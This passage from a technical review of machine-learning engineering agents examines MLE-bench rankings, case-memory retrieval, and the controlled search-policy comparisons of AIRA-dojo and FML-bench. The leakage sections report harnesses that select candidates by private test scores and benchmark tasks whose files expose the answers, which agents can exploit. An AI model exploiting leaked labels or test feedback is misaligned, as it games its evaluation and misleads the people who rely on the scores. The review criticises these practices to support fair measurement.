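| Score after the first round | 0.0641 | 0.0653 | 80.04% | 80.31% |
| Experiments the LLM judge accepted | 43% | 44% | 42% | 56% |
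| Prompt tokens | 877,000 | 913,000 | 625,000 | 929,000 |
| Running time in minutes | 160 | 160 | 141 | 138 |

The memory did not reliably improve scores. With it, error on NOMAD was slightly higher and accuracy on Spaceship Titanic slightly better, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.20 and p = 0.11). The gain of half a percentage point on Spaceship Titanic is also less than half the gap of about 1.2 points Stocker found between one run's validation scores and its scores on Kaggle's public leaderboard.

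The only clear result is that memory increased prompt token use. Every Spaceship Titanic run with memory used more prompt tokens than every run without it, and the average rose by 49%. Running time and the number of debugging rounds hardly changed.

Stocker concludes that the memory made the agent more consistent. The scores did vary less with memory in both competitions, but four runs give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. The variance without memory was about twice as large in one competition and three times as large in the other, and a ratio of nine would turn up about once in 20 comparisons even if the two conditions were the same. The judge's higher acceptance rate on Spaceship Titanic could also be chance (p = 0.31), and the rate did not differ on NOMAD.

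Stocker also reports that all 108 logged retrievals passed a check for plausible reuse, which compares the new program with the retrieved one. The log seems to contain only the successes, because the per-run statistics list 236 retrievals, of which 108 passed. The check measures only similarity, so passing it doesn't show that the retrieved program caused the new one.

These tests gave the memory unusually favourable conditions. Before each run it already held 60 successful cases, 30 from each of the two competitions, so the agent could retrieve earlier solutions to the same task. Collecting 30 cases took at least 30 earlier rounds, almost four times as many as in a test run. Yet the memory gave no visible advantage in the first-round scores. The design is meant to let experience from one competition help in another, but the experiment does not test this, and Stocker leaves it to future work.

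### What retrieval adds when the model knows Kaggle

A case bank adds little when a model already starts with the right kind of program. Nearly all the stored cases used boosted trees, sometimes combined with random forests, and Gemma would probably have tried these on tabular data anyway. Stocker also used MLE-bench's procedure to grade one NOMAD run without memory, and seven of the run's eight programs scored well enough for a silver medal.

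The same question applies to MLE-STAR. For images it mostly used EfficientNet and the Vision Transformer, which date from 2019 and 2021. Both must have appeared many times in Gemini 2.0 Flash's training data, so the search probably steered the model's choice more than it supplied new knowledge. A search should help most with methods newer than the training data. The paper's only example of this is RealMLP, a neural network for tabular data published in 2024, but MLE-STAR's search did not find it. MLE-STAR used it correctly once a person added a description.

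Recent systems also score highly without searching for methods. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports a medal rate of 70.2% on all 75 competitions of MLE-bench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview. Its agent could use the network only to download software packages and public model checkpoints (files of trained weights). On the Lite subset it won medals in 80.3% of runs, against 63.6% for MLE-STAR with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The backbone models and harnesses differ, so this does not show that searching for methods is useless, but a strong agent can evidently score well without it. ScienceFlow still benefits from retrieval, since a downloaded checkpoint contains training that the agent could never do in 24 hours.

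### Can the search return the winning solution?

Winners of Kaggle competitions often publish their methods and code. MLE-STAR's search prompt includes the full description of the competition and asks for models "to win the above competition", so a search could easily return the winner's own report. Nam and colleagues do not describe blocking Kaggle pages or inspecting the search results.

MLE-STAR also addresses a related risk, that the LLM saw discussions of these competitions during training. The test paired each of 25 top discussion posts, from seven of the 22 competitions, with MLE-STAR's three final solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether each program merely copied and pasted the discussion, and it labelled all 75 pairs "Novel" rather than "Same". A program that used the winner's choice of model and main trick but had its own code could easily pass. The test also compared solutions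 with a fixed set of posts instead of the pages MLE-STAR had retrieved. The result makes wholesale copying less likely in those seven competitions, but it is little evidence of whether MLE-STAR borrowed ideas.

Stocker's memory holds only programs the agent wrote itself, so it cannot return a winner's report. But the test deliberately drew on solutions to the same competition. On a benchmark, this would amount to extra search time from earlier runs. A fair test of transfer would have to remove every case from the competition under test.

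Other developers decided in advance what outside knowledge their agents could use. ML-Master 2.0, which Stocker reviews, started with a store of advice from 407 Kaggle competitions outside the benchmark. ScienceFlow's network restrictions prevent its agent from reading winners' write-ups, although a public checkpoint could have been trained on a competition's data. Gome, a Microsoft agent that shares RD-Agent's code, ran under what *Reasoning as Gradient* calls a "closed-world protocol", which excludes external knowledge so that the comparison is about the agent's design. It won medals in 35.1% of attempts with 12 hours and one GPU.

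These restrictions cover only what an agent retrieves during a run. A backbone model trained on the winning solutions can still reproduce them without network access.

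## MLE-bench: how the systems are ranked and where the ranking misleads

Most medal rates quoted so far come from MLE-bench, and developers of new agents cite its public leaderboard as evidence that their architecture works. OpenAI built the benchmark to compare complete systems with human competitors, so a leaderboard score does not separate the contribution of a search tree or a case bank from that of the backbone model.

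### From 5,673 competitions to 75

Chan and colleagues started with the 5,673 finished competitions in Kaggle's public records. They dropped those hosted by Kaggle's users, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept competitions that resemble current machine-learning work and whose grading they could reproduce. This left 75 for the benchmark, plus seven on which developers can test their agents without tuning them to the 75.

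Each task consists of a description, a dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the final human leaderboard. For tasks that needed a new test set, OpenAI usually held out 10% of the public training data. To check that the new test set resembled the original, the team scored the competition's example submission on both. Example submissions are typically dummy predictions, so this check would catch a large difference but could miss a subtle one.

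The agent writes its predictions to a file, and the grading code scores the file locally and finds where that score would place on the human leaderboard. In a competition with 4,000 teams, 400th place is enough for bronze, 200th for silver and 18th for gold. MLE-bench applies these thresholds even where Kaggle itself gave no medals. While working, an agent can check whether its file is valid using a local server, which never returns a score. Human entrants often get a public-leaderboard score for up to five submissions a day, whereas the agent has only its own validation score.

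The rules require a trained model to produce the predictions, so the backbone model may not write answers from memory. They also forbid looking up solutions online. OpenAI supplies one tool that uses GPT-4o to check the agent's logs for violations and another that compares the submitted code with the competition's top 50 notebooks. Similarity above 60% to any notebook disqualifies the attempt.

### Complexity groups and subsets

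MLE-bench groups its 75 competitions by engineers' estimates of working time, with 22 rated low complexity (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours). Many teams run only the low-complexity group, called the Lite set, because its data take up 158 GB, compared with 3.3 TB for all 75.

Results on Lite don't reliably predict results on the whole benchmark. RD-Agent with GPT-5 and a later version of MLE-STAR with Gemini 2.5 Pro both won medals in 68.2% of Lite runs, but in only 35.1% and 44.0% of runs over all 75 competitions. Lite is also a weak test of performance on tabular data, since only four of its 22 tasks are tabular, while ten involve images.

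Some recent studies use a 30-task subset that OpenAI introduced for its own model reports. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, use this subset but replace one competition because of its licence. Their version leans towards medium tasks (five low, 21 medium and four high), so its medal rates are not comparable with those on all 75 tasks.

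The standard machine for the 24-hour runs has 36 processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one A10 GPU. OpenAI asks for at least three runs (seeds) of every competition.

### The standings

The table shows selected entries as of March 2026, with one standard error over the runs. The last two rows come from a separate list, for reasons explained below.

| System | Backbone model | Medal rate, all 75 | GPUs and time per run | Date of entry |
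|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 64.4% ± 1.2 | One A800, 24 hours | 23 February 2026 |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1% ± 0.4 | One A100, 24 hours | 6 March 2026 |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62.7% ± 0.8 | Two H100s, 24 hours | 17 February 2026 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.3% ± 1.3 | One H200, 12 hours | 14 February 2026 |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.3% ± 0.8 | One H100, 24 hours | 5 January 2026 |
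| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 56.4% ± 2.5 | Two RTX 4090s, 24 hours | 16 December 2025 |
| RD-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1% ± 0.4 | One V100, 12 hours | 26 September 2025 |
| Disarray (separate list) | Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 77.8% ± 0.4 | One A100, 24 hours | 3 February 2026 |
| LoongFlow (separate list) | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 62.7% ± 0.8 | Two A10s or H20s, 24 hours | 9 February 2026 |

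Chen and colleagues note in slides for ICML 2026 that MARS ranked first in February. The Famou-Agent entry that passed it is dated six days later.

OpenAI then paused submissions in a note of 24 April, according to warlockee (2026), a developer of the agent Orze. Three days later, AIBuildAI announced the next big jump, a score of 70.7% by the second version of its agent. On 14 May, warlockee filed a result despite the pause, in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, to have it on record.

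*AIBuildAI-2* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) breaks that figure down into 81.8% on the low group, 73.7% on the medium group and 46.7% on the high group. These percentages correspond to 18 of 22, 28 of 38 and 7 of 15, which is consistent with a single run, though three runs can also average to whole numbers. The paper compares the overall figure with a copy of the leaderboard from 18 March, and it beats every entry in the main table.

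AIBuildAI-2 is also the closest to a case-based system among those at the top of the ranking. It draws on about 1,000 documents condensed from technical blogs, library manuals and public code, sorted into about 30 topics. After each run, another agent adds notes to this store on what worked and what failed. Zhang and colleagues credit the store for much of the system's strength, but the ranking alone can't confirm this because the rival systems differ in many other ways.

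### Test scores that reach the agent

A footnote to the leaderboard's "Known Leakage" column warns that agents can exploit some tasks in their current form, and says that OpenAI will mark an entry when its developers report using leaked test labels. In the version that included the February 2026 entries, only Disarray and LoongFlow were marked. A dash in the column therefore means only that the developers reported no use of leaked labels, whether or not anyone checked.

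A member of the LoongFlow team, hundredwz (2026), submitted results from three runs in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. Another GitHub user pointed out that the harness graded every candidate on the private test set. The harness then used the grades to decide which candidates to develop further. This is oracle selection at every step of the search, so the final test score is too optimistic, even though LoongFlow did not find answers in the data.

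The critic asked for a separate leaderboard. Another user replied that nobody can tell whether teams that keep their code private do the same thing. A maintainer at OpenAI answered that teams did not have to provide source code or full details of their method, and accepted the entry on 20 February. OpenAI later moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a separate list. Disarray's developers had reported that it used test-set feedback but had not published its code, so outsiders cannot measure how much the feedback helped. Disarray's lead is largest on the high group, where it won medals in 71.1% of runs, while no entry in the main table passed 47%.

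The separation does not catch every case. KAPSO, listed in the main table at 50.7% under the name Leeroo, grades each valid submission on the test set and stops as soon as one wins a medal, so it cannot lose a medal by choosing the wrong final candidate. The public code of FM-Agent, the system behind Famou-Agent, included an example for one competition that ranked candidates by test score plus a bonus for medals. The Famou-Agent team has said that its agent gets feedback only from a separate validation set.

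By May, the submission form included a statement that the harness shows the agent no signals derived from the test set. The Orze entry has this statement ticked. Its score of 90.9% on Lite, from a single run, would have equalled Disarray's. However, warlockee's list of 22 competitions includes Spaceship Titanic, which is not in Lite, and omits the New York taxi competition, which is. Orze won gold on Spaceship Titanic and no medal on the taxi competition. Warlockee blames the missing medal on a fault in the grader. On the official list, Orze's score is 19 of 22, or 86.4%.

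### Broken tasks

Several tasks leak the answers to the agent, and at least one lacks data that the agent needs. Brilliantov and colleagues found faults in four of their 30 tasks and fixed them without changing the test rows or the private answers.

| Competition | Fault in OpenAI's preparation script | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the coupling between atoms in a molecule (champs-scalar-coupling) | The 3D structures of the test molecules were missing | Supply structures for all molecules, as Kaggle did |
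| Outlining structures in kidney images (hubmap-kidney-segmentation) | The test folder contained the correct outlines | Remove those files |
| Locating a smartphone by satellite (smartphone-decimeter-2022) | The test folder contained the log of the precise receiver from which the true positions were calculated | Delete the log and keep the phones' own logs |
| Recognising gestures (multi-modal-gesture-recognition) | The test archive was an exact copy of labelled data | Empty the label field in every sample |

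Each competition counts for 1.3 points of the medal rate on the full benchmark, so the three leaks can raise a system's rate there by up to four points, more than the gap between first and fifth place in the main table. On the 30-task subset, they can raise it by up to ten. The Lite set has a separate leak in a competition on predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed, where one column holds the giver's username, which reveals the outcome.

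A leak helps only an agent that finds it. AIDE's backbone model sees a short preview of the data and writes a script, while a coding agent can open every file in the folder. Unrepaired leaks may therefore favour coding agents over older harnesses such as AIDE, so comparing them requires the repaired tasks.

The maintainers knew about all four faults but postponed the fixes to avoid invalidating earlier entries. They plan to release the fixes together in a second version of the benchmark with a new leaderboard. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, the official scripts still had the faults in October 2026.

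Crowded human leaderboards cause a different problem. In three of the Lite competitions, the best and median human scores are almost equal, so a tiny change in score can decide a medal. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they entered a live Kaggle competition on heart disease, scored by AUROC (a perfect score is 1). AIBuildAI-2 scored 0.95529 and placed 288th of 4,371, while its predecessor scored about 0.0004 lower, at 0.95492, and placed 2,071st.

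### Contamination

All 75 competitions had finished by mid-2024, so a backbone model trained later may have read the winning solutions. OpenAI tried to limit this by leaving out datasets that are popular outside Kaggle, but its tools would not detect a remembered idea in newly written code. Chan and colleagues had to abandon a test of Gemini 1.5 Pro because its provider's filter kept blocking the output as recitation, meaning text too close to existing sources. This hints at memorised material, though the filter may also react to standard code.

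Contamination distorts the comparison between agents and people more than the comparison between harnesses that share a backbone model, since both harnesses benefit from what that model has memorized. Agents can also use models published years after a competition closed, which the human competitors didn't have. A growing knowledge store can add to the contamination if it keeps notes from earlier runs on the same competition, as Stocker's case memory did. Brilliantov and colleagues checked for contamination directly and added tasks from NatureBench, a newer benchmark built on published scientific research.

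### What else differs between two entries

Even with clean tasks, two entries seldom differ only in architecture. Famou-Agent 2.0 scored 59.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.4% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. That 4.8-point gain is larger than its lead over fifth place. AIDE gained far more from newer models.

Running time also matters. PiEvolve, with the same models and type of GPU, reached 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24, yet the official ranking lists 12-hour runs, 24-hour runs and one 36-hour entry together. Hardware ranges from one V100 with 12 processor cores to two H100s with 48, which can train large networks many times faster. These differences would hardly have mattered in 2024. Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4o on no GPU, one GPU and two, and got medal rates of 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2%. They found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. Stronger agents train larger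 models and keep the hardware busy, so the 2024 result doesn't justify ignoring hardware differences now.

Chance may also explain some of the gaps between systems. Famou-Agent leads AIBuildAI by 1.3 points, or one medal in 75 competitions. It leads MLEvolve by 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, and three runs give only a rough estimate of that error. Brilliantov and colleagues observe that published results rarely use more than three seeds and that the winning margin can be smaller than the spread between runs.

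One pair of entries comes close to a fair test of the harness. The first Famou-Agent and version 2.0 both ran for 24 hours with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same type of machine, and the score rose from 43.6% to 59.6%. The 16-point gain is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear because of the dispute over test-set feedback.

Brilliantov and colleagues attribute the lack of better comparisons to cost. Running all 75 competitions three times takes up to 5,400 GPU hours per system. At the A100 prices they give, $24 to $85 a day, that comes to between $5,400 and about $19,000 before LLM fees, and a fair comparison requires spending that again for every rival system and backbone model.

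## AIRA-dojo and FML-Bench: controlled comparisons of search methods

Leaderboard entries differ in much more than their search methods, but two teams have compared search methods with most other factors held fixed. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran several search policies on Kaggle competitions inside one framework, AIRA-dojo. In *FML-bench* (2026), Zou, Lam and colleagues ran six existing agents on machine-learning research tasks with the same backbone model and code editor.

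### An agent as a policy and a set of operators

Toledo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, presented their study at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They treat an agent's work as a search over a graph. Each node is a candidate solution, and each arrow runs from a candidate to a new one that the agent made from it. The structure is a graph and not strictly a tree because a crossover merges two candidates and so gives the new one two parents. Five components define an agent:

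| Component | What it does | AIDE's version |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness function | Estimates how good a candidate is | The validation score that the script prints |
| Selection policy | Picks one or more earlier candidates to work on | A broken script if there is one to repair, otherwise the best script |
| Operators | Make a new candidate from the ones picked | Draft, debug and improve, plus a summary of earlier attempts |
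| Operator policy | Decides which operator to apply | A fixed rule: draft until there are enough drafts, then debug broken scripts and improve working ones |
| Termination rule | Ends the search | A time limit or a maximum number of candidates |

This division lets researchers test the policy and the operators separately. They can replace AIDE's greedy policy with MCTS and leave the prompts alone, so that any change in the medal rate comes from the policy, or keep the greedy policy and rewrite the prompts to measure the effect of the operators.

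The effect of the fitness function is harder to isolate because each script calculates its own score, so an operator that writes better evaluation code also gives the search policy a better signal. Toledo and colleagues prompt the LLM to use five-fold cross-validation in every script.

### Greedy search, MCTS and evolution

Toledo and colleagues built three agents that use the same operators. Each submits the candidate with the best validation score and stops repairing a broken script after ten attempts or 12 hours.

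The greedy agent follows AIDE's policy and always works on the best script.

The MCTS agent selects a leaf by the UCT rule, generates five children from it and repairs any that crash. The exploration constant is 0.25, and the harness rescales all scores so that the worst seen in the run is 0 and the best is 1.

The rescaling gives scores much more influence than they had in SELA. Suppose the search has passed through a node ten times, five of them through child A and one through child B. The exploration bonus is 0.25 × √(2.303 / 5) = 0.17 for A and 0.25 × √(2.303 / 1) = 0.38 for B. The search therefore chooses A over B if A's average score is more than 0.21 higher, which is about a fifth of the distance between the worst and best scripts so far. In the SELA example, the margin was 0.70.

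The evolutionary agent keeps a population of fixed size and makes five candidates per generation. It draws parents with probability proportional to their rescaled scores, so a script whose score is halfway between the worst and the best is half as likely to be chosen as the best script. With a fixed probability it improves one parent, and otherwise it uses crossover. The new candidates replace the weakest members of the population.

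### New instructions for the backbone model

Toledo and colleagues also rewrote AIDE's operators, making three changes.

The first is a complexity cue that depends on how many children the chosen candidate already has. The prompt specifies a minimal, low-risk tweak for fewer than two children, a moderate upgrade for two or three, and a substantial extension, such as stacking several models, for five or more. (The published formula omits the case of exactly four.) AIDE's prompt, by contrast, always specifies one atomic change, however often the same script has failed to improve. With the new cue, a greedy agent stuck on one script makes bolder changes as it keeps returning to that script, so the prompt provides some of the exploration that MCTS builds into its search policy.

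The second change limits memory. When the model drafts or improves, it sees only the other attempts made from the same parent, which should discourage it from repeating them. When it debugs, it sees the whole chain of earlier repairs. These rules address two faults that Wang and colleagues found in AIDE's trees, where the model wrote identical children of one node and undid its own fixes.

The third change is a prompt instruction for reasoning models to think through the problem before answering. The new operators produced about twice as many tokens as AIDE's.

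### The experiment

The tests used the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite. Each run had 24 hours, one H200 GPU (much faster than the A10 in OpenAI's standard machine), 24 processor cores and 100 GB of memory. Each script could run for up to four hours, compared with nine in OpenAI's tests. A preliminary test had shown that the shorter limit did not reduce performance and led to more working scripts. Agents could use the internet only to download software packages and model checkpoints.

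The main backbone model was DeepSeek R1, which the team ran on their own servers to avoid rate limits. They did 20 runs per competition with R1 and 10 with OpenAI's o3. Across the 22 competitions, testing one agent with R1 takes 440 runs, or more than 10,000 GPU hours.

| Operators | Search policy | Backbone model | Medal rate | Gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE's | Greedy | DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% | |
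| AIDE's | MCTS | DeepSeek R1 | No gain over greedy | |
| AIDE's | Evolution | DeepSeek R1 | No gain over greedy | |
| New | Greedy | DeepSeek R1 | 45.5% | 27% |
| New | MCTS | DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 25.7% |
| New | Evolution | DeepSeek R1 | Between 39.8% and 47% | |
| AIDE's | Greedy | o1-preview | 45.9% | |
| AIDE's | Greedy | o3 | Below 45.9% | |
| New | Greedy | o3 | Similar to R1 | About 28.7% |
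| New | MCTS | o3 | Similar to R1 | 30.9% |

The abstract gives the overall gain as 39.6% to 47.7%. The results section has the slightly different figures in the table.

### Operators mattered more than the policy

The search policy made almost no difference with AIDE's operators. Toledo and colleagues tried MCTS with exploration constants of 0 (no exploration bonus), 0.25 and 0.75, and the medal rates differed only marginally. They also ran AIDE without its summary of earlier attempts, and the medal rate hardly changed.

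Changing the operators under a greedy policy raised the medal rate by 5.7 points. Replacing greedy search with MCTS then added 1.5 points. In a later test of the greedy agent, with 20 runs on each of the same 22 competitions, the standard error was 1.5 points. If the other agents vary about as much, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The gain from the operators is then 2.7 standard errors, while the gain from MCTS could easily be due to chance. Gold medals also show no consistent advantage for either search method, since greedy search won slightly more of them with R1 and MCTS won slightly more with o3.

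The data from Toledo and colleagues support the conclusion that better prompts helped and that no policy clearly beat greedy search within 24 hours. Because they made the three operator changes together, this comparison doesn't show which of them helped. They conclude that the interplay between policy and operators is critical, but for that to be true, MCTS would have to gain more over greedy search with the new operators than with the old ones, and the observed difference is too small to show that it did.

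The computing environment had a larger effect than the new operators and MCTS combined. With the same policy and operators, AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of OpenAI's runs and 45.9% of the runs in AIRA-dojo, a gain of 10.7 points. Toledo and colleagues attribute this gain to their framework, but their runs also used a faster GPU and a shorter time limit per script. A developer who compared a new agent in AIRA-dojo with OpenAI's published AIDE score would therefore attribute about ten points to the agent's design that came from the environment.

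### Longer runs and more seeds

The agents' ranking changed over the day-long runs. There was a notable gap between the greedy and MCTS agents after three hours, but all the agents were about level after ten, and meaningful differences appeared only after 19 hours. To see what happens in longer runs, Toledo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 hours per run and ten runs per competition.

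AIDE stopped improving, while both agents with the new operators kept improving until about 50 hours. The MCTS agent then got worse, and the greedy agent peaked at about 53% before it also declined. MCTS theory would predict the opposite, because exploration should help most in long searches. Both declines came from overfitting, as validation scores kept rising while test results fell. Choosing solutions by validation score had already lowered the agents' medal rates by 9 to 13 points at 24 hours, and a later section covers attempts to close that gap.

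Toledo and colleagues ran the greedy agent with o3 on all 75 competitions, 20 times each. It won medals in 31.6% (± 0.8) of runs overall, with rates of 55.0% on low-complexity competitions, 22.0% on medium and 21.7% on high. The team had raised the low-complexity rate from 47.7% to 55.0% by asking o3 for more reasoning effort, speeding up the file system and storing downloaded models locally. None of these changes concerned search.

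The Lite average moves slowly because only 12 of its 22 competitions can do much to distinguish two good agents. The agent never won a medal on five of the others, and it won one in at least 19 of 20 runs on each of the remaining five.

They also offer evidence on whether the model used the leaked answers in MLE-bench. Only one of 20 runs on the kidney-image competition won a medal, and no run won a medal in the smartphone or gesture competitions. The prompts forbid exploratory data analysis, so the model probably never found the answers.

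Toledo and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per competition and preferably 20. They used their 20-run results to simulate studies with fewer runs and found that the same agents could rank quite differently. Most leaderboard entries run all 75 competitions three times, which takes 225 runs. Toledo and colleagues prefer running the Lite set ten times, which takes 220 runs and ranks agents more reliably but on a less varied set of tasks.

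### FML-bench: six agents with one code editor

Zou and colleagues chose 18 research tasks instead of Kaggle pipelines, covering ten areas that include privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. In each task, the agent has to improve an established method from a public codebase. In one, a network learns pairs of handwritten digits one after another, and the agent must stop it forgetting the earlier pairs. Each agent gets 100 validation runs, each taking at most 40 minutes on a GPU.

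The framework edits the code, runs the experiments and reports the scores in the same way for every agent. The editor makes one LLM call per edit. After the last step, the framework tests the version with the best validation score once on held-out data. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and ran three times on each task, for a total of 324 runs. Zhengyao Jiang, the first author of the AIDE paper, is a co-author.

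The main score is the normalized improvement:

$$\hat{p} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p_{agent} - p_{baseline}}{|p_{best} - p_{worst}|}\right)$$

Here $p_{best}$ and $p_{worst}$ are the best and worst values that the metric allows. Raising accuracy from 65% to 70% scores 0.05. When a lower value is better, the numerator changes sign. Three tasks have no worst possible value, so the baseline replaces $p_{worst}$. Halving the error on one of these tasks scores 0.5.

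The table also separates the tasks by "opportunity density", which the next part explains. The last two columns show averages of the published results for each task.

| Agent | How it searches | All 18 tasks | Nine "dense" tasks | Nine "sparse" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal of past experiments | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
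| AIDE | Greedy tree search | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution in several separate populations | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | A batch of ideas, each tested in its own chain | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | The MCTS agent of Toledo and colleagues | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch is the simplest of the six agents. It holds one version of the code and keeps a change only if the validation score strictly improves. It has no tree, population or journal, yet it nearly matched the most elaborate agent.

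Two tasks account for most of the spread in scores, although Zou and colleagues describe the top two agents as well above the rest. On the handwritten-digit task, the top two scored 0.349 and 0.375, while AIDE scored 0.113. Without that task, AIDE's average matches theirs. On a task about hiding which images a model was trained on, three agents scored about 0.5 and the other three scored almost zero. Without these two tasks, the six agents' averages range from 0.143 to 0.165, and Autoresearch is fourth. There were only three runs per task, and results on the digit task varied widely. The AI Scientist v2 had a standard deviation of 0.339 there, about as large as its average.

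AIRA came last in FML-bench, while Toledo and colleagues found that their MCTS agent did best, possibly because the two studies control different things. In FML-bench, each agent keeps its own prompts, memory and set of actions, so operators and policy vary together, and the ranking cannot show the effect of policy alone. The common editor also replaces the code-writing step that Toledo and colleagues designed their operators for. The tasks start from working code and allow 100 steps, or at most 20 expansions with five children each, which leaves little time for a broad search. On average, AIRA first beat the baseline at about step 16, compared with step 9 for Autoresearch.

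### Dense and sparse opportunities

Zou and colleagues attribute the hill-climber's success to the kind of task. On tasks they call dense in opportunities, many small edits raise the score, and greedy search accumulates the gains. On sparse tasks, most edits fail, and greedy search stalls because it discards everything that does not immediately improve the score, while a tree or population keeps alternatives to build on. Autoresearch had the highest score of the six agents on the dense half of the tasks and the second-lowest on the sparse half.

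Their measure of density does not quite match this explanation. For each run they take

$$\phi_{opp} = \frac{\sum_{k \in P} imp_k}{\sum_{k \in P} d_k / d_{max}}$$

where $imp_k$ is the improvement over the baseline at step $k$, $d_k$ is the distance of the code from the baseline, $d_{max}$ is the largest such distance in the run, and $P$ contains only the steps that beat the baseline. Failed steps drop out, so the measure captures how large the successful gains were and not how often edits succeeded. Suppose one edit in 100 works and gains 0.3 at the greatest distance. The density is 0.3, above the cut-off of 0.13, and the task counts as dense. If 50 edits each gain 0.02 at half the greatest distance, the density is 1.0 / 25 = 0.04, and the task counts as sparse. The measure also comes from the agents' own results, so it can describe a task only after the agents have run on it.

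The evidence on the sparse half is narrow too. The AI Scientist v2 beat Autoresearch there by 0.067 to 0.035, but nearly all of the difference comes from two of the nine tasks, one on images with misleading colours and one on learning image features without labels. The two agents did about equally well on the other seven. Autoresearch, the hill-climber, failed on the two sparse tasks with the highest density.

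### An agent that changes its policy

Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch to test the idea. It begins like Autoresearch and tracks its best validation result. If the normalized improvement has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, the agent switches permanently to a broader search. It then starts up to three branches from the best versions it has found, or fewer if little of the budget remains, and works on them in turn. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism, and hyperparameter changes do not count.

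The switching test covers the previous 50 steps, so the agent spends at least the first half of its budget on greedy search. On a task such as classifying office photographs, where no agent gained more than 0.015 on the test set, it will nearly always switch at the first opportunity, leaving about 16 steps for each of three branches.

AdaptiveSearch scored 0.208 on average, ahead of The AI Scientist v2 (0.193) and Autoresearch (0.192). It won 58.6% of its head-to-head comparisons, compared with 56.2% for each of the other two. It scored 0.345 on the dense tasks, just below Autoresearch, and 0.071 on the sparse ones, the best of the seven.

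These margins are small for three runs per task, and the test was not independent because Zou and colleagues designed the agent after seeing the results on the same 18 tasks. In its second phase, the agent also judges whether a branch has moved far enough from the baseline by using the greatest distance any run reached on that task in the main experiment. An agent would not have this number for a new problem. The switching rule needs only the agent's own scores, so someone could test it on other tasks without that distance.

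### Does diversity help?

One argument for trees and populations is that they produce more varied candidates. Zou and colleagues measured variety with GraphCodeBERT, a model that turns a program into a vector and pays attention to how data flows through it. One of their measures, spread, is the average distance of a run's programs from their centre:

$$D_{spread} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert e_t - \bar{e} \rVert_2$$

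Here $e_t$ is the vector for the code at step $t$, $\bar{e}$ is the average vector, and $n$ is the number of steps that gave a valid result. Another measure, uniqueness, is the number of clusters of similar programs divided by $n$. Over the 324 runs, neither measure correlated significantly with the final improvement (0.09 for spread, p = 0.09; 0.01 for uniqueness, p = 0.82).

They report instead that successful runs moved further from the baseline and in fewer directions. Those correlations are also weak (0.115 and −0.140), and neither is significant within the dense tasks or within the sparse ones. Early progress, measured as the average best-so-far score over the run, had a much stronger correlation with the final result (0.78), partly because the final score is the end point of the same curve.

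The benchmark's first paper, *FML-bench* by Zou, Lam and colleagues (October 2025, revised February 2026), came to the opposite conclusion using the same formula for spread. It reports a positive correlation between diversity and performance on five of eight tasks, strongest on the digit task (0.84) and learning from few examples (0.63). It also concludes that broad exploration works better, because The AI Scientist v1 ranked first on four tasks. In the 2026 study, that agent tied for last, although its spread was the second highest of the six agents.

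Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. The most serious is that the agents in the 2025 study completed different numbers of steps. The AI Scientist finished all 100 steps, AIDE finished 54% or 69% depending on its backbone model, and the coding agent Claude Code finished 7%. AIDE ran on a cloud service that sometimes failed, and Claude Code often ended its own runs early. An agent that stops after a few steps has little chance to vary its code or improve its score. On the digit task, where the correlation was strongest, Claude Code completed 2% of its steps, had the lowest diversity and scored below the baseline.

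The 2025 study's scoring also favoured agents with more varied results. It used oracle selection, taking the best test score at any step and then the best of three rounds, again by test score. If two agents write equally good programs on average, the one with more varied results will have the higher maximum, even if its validation scores would never have identified that program. The 2026 study chose the final version by validation score, so an agent got credit for a good program only if its validation score identified it.

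The 2025 agents also used different models and tools. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.1, while the other two used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. AIDE could edit only one file at a time. Any of these differences could have affected both diversity and performance.

However, the later study does not settle the question either. The 2025 paper calculated a correlation for each task, apparently from 15 runs, whereas the 2026 study pooled all the tasks. Scores differ far more between tasks than between agents, from about 0.01 on the office photographs to about 0.9 on making a language model forget its training data. The vectors add up over the length of the code, so longer programs can also show a larger spread. Pooling could therefore hide a real effect of diversity within a task. With 18 runs of each task, Zou and colleagues could repeat the earlier calculation without new experiments.

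*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a paper on agents that propose research ideas, cites further evidence for diversity. Audran-Reiss, who also worked on AIRA-dojo, and colleagues found in 2025 that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on MLE-bench. A measure of diversity based on ideas can disagree with one based on programs, because two different ideas, such as using one pretrained network or another, can lead to very similar code.

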